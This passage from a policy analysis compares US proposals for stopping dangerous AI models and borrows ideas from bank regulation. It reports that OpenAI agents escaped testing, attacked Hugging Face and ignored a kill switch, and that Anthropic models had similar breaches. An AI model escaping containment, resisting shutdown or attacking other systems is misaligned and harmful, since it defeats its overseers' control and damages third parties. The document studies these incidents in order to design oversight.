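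The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government, and those reasons may be hard to separate from concern about catastrophic risk.

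### Referrals without an answer

The bill would require the largest developers to hire private inspectors licensed by the Commerce Department. An inspector that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide and does not require an explanation if the Secretary does nothing.

The Secretary must report to Congress twice a year on the use of these powers, including every order issued, renewed or lifted, but not referrals that led to no order. As with the FSOC's power to designate firms, a company can challenge an order more easily than the public can challenge a failure to act. A duty to answer each referral within ten days, with a confidential copy to Congress, would close most of this gap without forcing the Secretary to suspend anything.

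The Secretary would also need specialists who can judge a referral. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to establish that office. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in its list of definitions, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no budget or staff for the implementing office.

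Relying on one official also makes the system more vulnerable to conflicts of interest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling chips. The department says it followed proper procedure in that case. Whatever the investigation finds, a Secretary's conflict of interest would matter more if no other official could act.

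In November, Politico reported that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. It would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas the July text blocks new state requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues mention no change to the emergency orders.

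Letting states keep stricter laws would give more authorities power over the same developer. It would also provide a backup if the federal government enforced its own rules weakly.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill. Congressional committees also have overlapping mandates. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and to protect their own jurisdictions, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI.

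### A kill switch and a judge

Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown of AI systems when they cause certain catastrophic incidents. As described, this power would come too late to prevent the first harm but could limit further damage.

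The bill would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. This may prove more useful than the government's power to order a shutdown, since an order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and had to be stopped manually.

If Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, they could conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law can authorise restrictions on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. Unless the Kill Switch Act included such a reference, a company could argue during an emergency that the Homeland Security order was invalid.

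Under Anthropic's draft bill, which became public on 16 October, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The threshold for damage or casualties is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Private evaluators would have to report such a risk to the department within 72 hours.

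Requiring a judge's consent as well as the department's would prevent some unjustified suspensions but also block some justified ones, as in joint rulemaking. In the delay model used earlier, the average wait rises from T to 2T if the judge takes as long as the department on average, because the judge starts only after the department has finished. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the extra delay might be small, but the judge would have to assess technical evidence that the department has only just received.

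Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it drafted, and its models were the ones the government suspended in June. It therefore has a commercial reason to want a judge involved, although the suspension gives other people a reason to want one too.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The waiting period would make caution the default, because the company would have to wait even if no official acted. Inaction bias would therefore not shorten the pause.

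### Review before release, or a new agency

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a proposal on 14 July for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

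Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body based on FINRA, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could work, but they compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They also warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They want neutral funders to pay for the standards, and they would require companies to provide both long-term funding and guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones.

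A 30-day review also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewing body misses the deadline. If the company may then release its model, an overworked body approves models by doing nothing. If the company must wait for an answer, the same body can block every release without making a decision.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set a much stricter default by barring the release of AI that meets its definition of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has also proposed an independent AI safety agency.

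The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would give companies a strong reason to want Congress to create the agency quickly. In the EU, by contrast, delays in setting up national authorities helped postpone companies' duties under the AI Act. But the pause would stop useful research as well as dangerous research, and opponents of AI development could prolong it by blocking the agency. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

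*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, describes an earlier Senate bill that would instead have put a review office inside the Commerce Department. That office would have answered to a single cabinet secretary from the start, but it would have had less distance from the president than an independent agency.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | When |
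| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once, with court review later |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | After the system causes one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of a listed kind | Once the judge agrees |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, once review is compulsory | Dangerous capabilities | Before release |
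| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the law itself | Advanced development or superintelligence | From the start |

Other bills would mainly add testers. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined a separate bill with the same name in November. Jacobs and Maloy also want the Energy Department to test advanced models for nuclear risks, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

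Dividing testing in this way makes sense because nuclear laboratories have knowledge that a general AI agency would lack. It causes delay only if every tester must approve a model before anyone can act. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government must always keep the authority to act, and must at first do the independent checking itself because no private market for it exists yet.

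### The Hugging Face breach

The dates below for the July attack by OpenAI's agents come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and coverage by Fortune and Axios, all published in August and September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Notice or response |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
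| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents as the likely source. A government official with more power probably could have done little more in that time, because the official would not have known which company to order to stop. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved more time than a different voting rule or a faster court.

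The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. If there had been an imminent risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Such deadlines help little when a company has not noticed the problem, as Anthropic's incidents show. Anthropic announced its three breaches on 30 July, but the tests went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. A 72-hour deadline would have started only when the company's later review found the breaches.

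### Decisions within hours, days and months

The first decision after the Hugging Face breach was to cut off the agents, which had to happen within hours. OpenAI was best placed to do this because it ran the models. Of the American proposals, the Kill Switch Act addresses this step most directly by requiring companies to keep a way to shut systems down.

Within days, somebody had to decide whether the models were safe to keep running, and OpenAI made that decision about its own models. The Commerce Secretary could have made it under the FRONTIER Act, and a judge could have made it under Anthropic's draft. Hassabis's standards body would review models before release, but Tom's Hardware reports that unreleased models took part in the attack. A company could therefore have an incident during testing, before it submitted anything for review.

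The threshold might still have stopped the Secretary from acting. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires only a risk of such harm, and a recent attack by AI agents on another company would be good evidence of that risk. But a Secretary who expects a lawsuit may wait for stronger proof, especially when the model earns its developer a lot of money.

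A lower threshold for milder measures would help. The bill already allows orders that restrict a model for particular uses, but it requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for these as for a complete suspension. Congress could let the Secretary halt one type of test for ten days on weaker evidence, and keep the higher standard for withdrawing a product from users.

| Decision | Who made it in July and August 2026 | Who could make it under the proposals |
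| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours: stop the agents | OpenAI, on the ninth day | The company |
| Days: restrict the models | OpenAI | Commerce Secretary or a federal judge |
| Months: set rules for testing | OpenAI, for its own tests | Under Secretary for AI Security, a standards body or a new agency |

Decisions that take months suit a larger group. Rules on how to isolate agents during tests affect every developer, and Homeland Security, the Energy Department and outside researchers all have relevant knowledge. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, which must cover how each company responds to serious incidents. The bill provides no substitute rules if the Under Secretary misses that deadline, and American financial regulators often missed theirs under Dodd-Frank. The Super Intelligence Force could usefully advise on AI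 safety rules, but its 120-day report will contain recommendations that an agency or Congress would still have to adopt.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

Most of these proposals deal with one model or company at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) focuses on weaknesses that build up across many companies. It applies ideas from post-2008 bank regulation to models that companies use internally. The paper is a design proposal and includes no experiments.

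In Mehta's system, people who find a problem, such as a company's own testers, outside researchers or government evaluators, report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to one of four working groups, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group agrees in advance on its first steps, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. Extreme cases go to the National Security Council.

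For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive incident reports and that NIST's AI testing centre evaluate them. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so its Secretary could settle a disagreement between them. But neither can force companies to report, and the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The incidents of 2026 support having a coordinator. Agents from two companies escaped during tests within a few months of each other, and Anthropic searched for its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had reported earlier, a coordinator could have asked other developers to check their tests right away.

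The second part of the system is modeled on the capital buffers that banks must hold. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as more isolation, more outside audits or slower release. Mehta proposes three measures for setting these safeguards.

The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used to train the model by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. The second, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, giving more weight to testers who are independent and have fuller access. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

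Access has a large effect on the second measure. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to a model counts in full, while an hour with ordinary outside access counts for a fifth as much. Suppose a company's own testers have full access and an independence score of 0.5, and outside testers have ordinary access and a score of 1. Then 1,000 hours of testing count as 500 if the company's team does them and 200 if the outside testers do.

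The Hugging Face breach reveals a weakness in the first measure. Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute and an autonomy score of 0.9. In an isolated test, its reach might be 0.01, so the product of the three is 0.9. If it escapes and its reach is really 0.5, the product should be 45, which is 50 times as high. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for very capable models and recalculate the product whenever their reach changes, but an escape changes the reach before anyone knows to recalculate.

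Mehta borrows six mechanisms from the Basel III bank standards and the institutions around them:

| In banking | Proposed version for AI |
| --- | --- |
| More capital for riskier assets | Stronger safeguards for riskier models |
| Extra rules for systemically important banks | Extra rules for systemically important AI companies |
| Buffers that rise in credit booms | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
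| Public disclosure of risks | Disclosure of computing use, test results and incidents |
| "Living wills" for failing banks | Plans for emergency shutdown and retirement of models |
| Technical expertise at central banks | Government staff who can check companies' claims |

The coordinator would decide when to tighten controls by consulting an index of how fast frontier capabilities are advancing. Mehta compares this index to the credit-to-GDP gap, but Edge and Liang found that the gap did not predict when countries used their buffers. The coordinator would also have discretion over how far to tighten them, so inaction bias could return.

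Mehta is more careful about manipulation of the measures. Banks have an incentive to choose models that make their assets look safe. The Basel rules now limit this by requiring that the total risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. For a bank that held only mortgages with a standard risk weight of 50%, the average risk weight could not fall below about 36%. Northern Rock's own models had cut its weight on home loans from 50% to 15%. Mehta wants a similar floor for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and a right for outsiders to audit the scores.

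The paper also addresses the risk that a government could abuse the coordinator's information to coerce companies or punish those out of political favour. It recommends legal limits on how officials use the data, court review and an expiry date for the scheme. The June suspension makes these protections look more necessary, whatever the government's reasons were.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking fails in several ways. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but there are no equivalent accounts of an AI system's capabilities. Investors and other banks constantly reassess a bank's risk through market prices, which do not track an AI company's safety in the same way. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, while credit cycles last for years. A central bank can lend in a crisis, but nobody has a comparable tool for a harmful AI system that is already spreading.

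Testing and isolation also differ from a bank's capital buffer, which absorbs losses after something has gone wrong. They make harm less likely, but past testing does not pay for the damage once an agent has entered another company's computers. Relaxing AI controls during a quiet period would not free anything comparable to the money that banks can use for new lending when their buffers are lowered.

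Mehta answers the objection that such measures could create false confidence by saying that governments and companies should first test them in exercises based on realistic incidents. These exercises would measure how quickly people identify and contain a problem. They would also need to show that better scores go with less severe incidents before a regulator could reasonably relax controls on a company with good scores.
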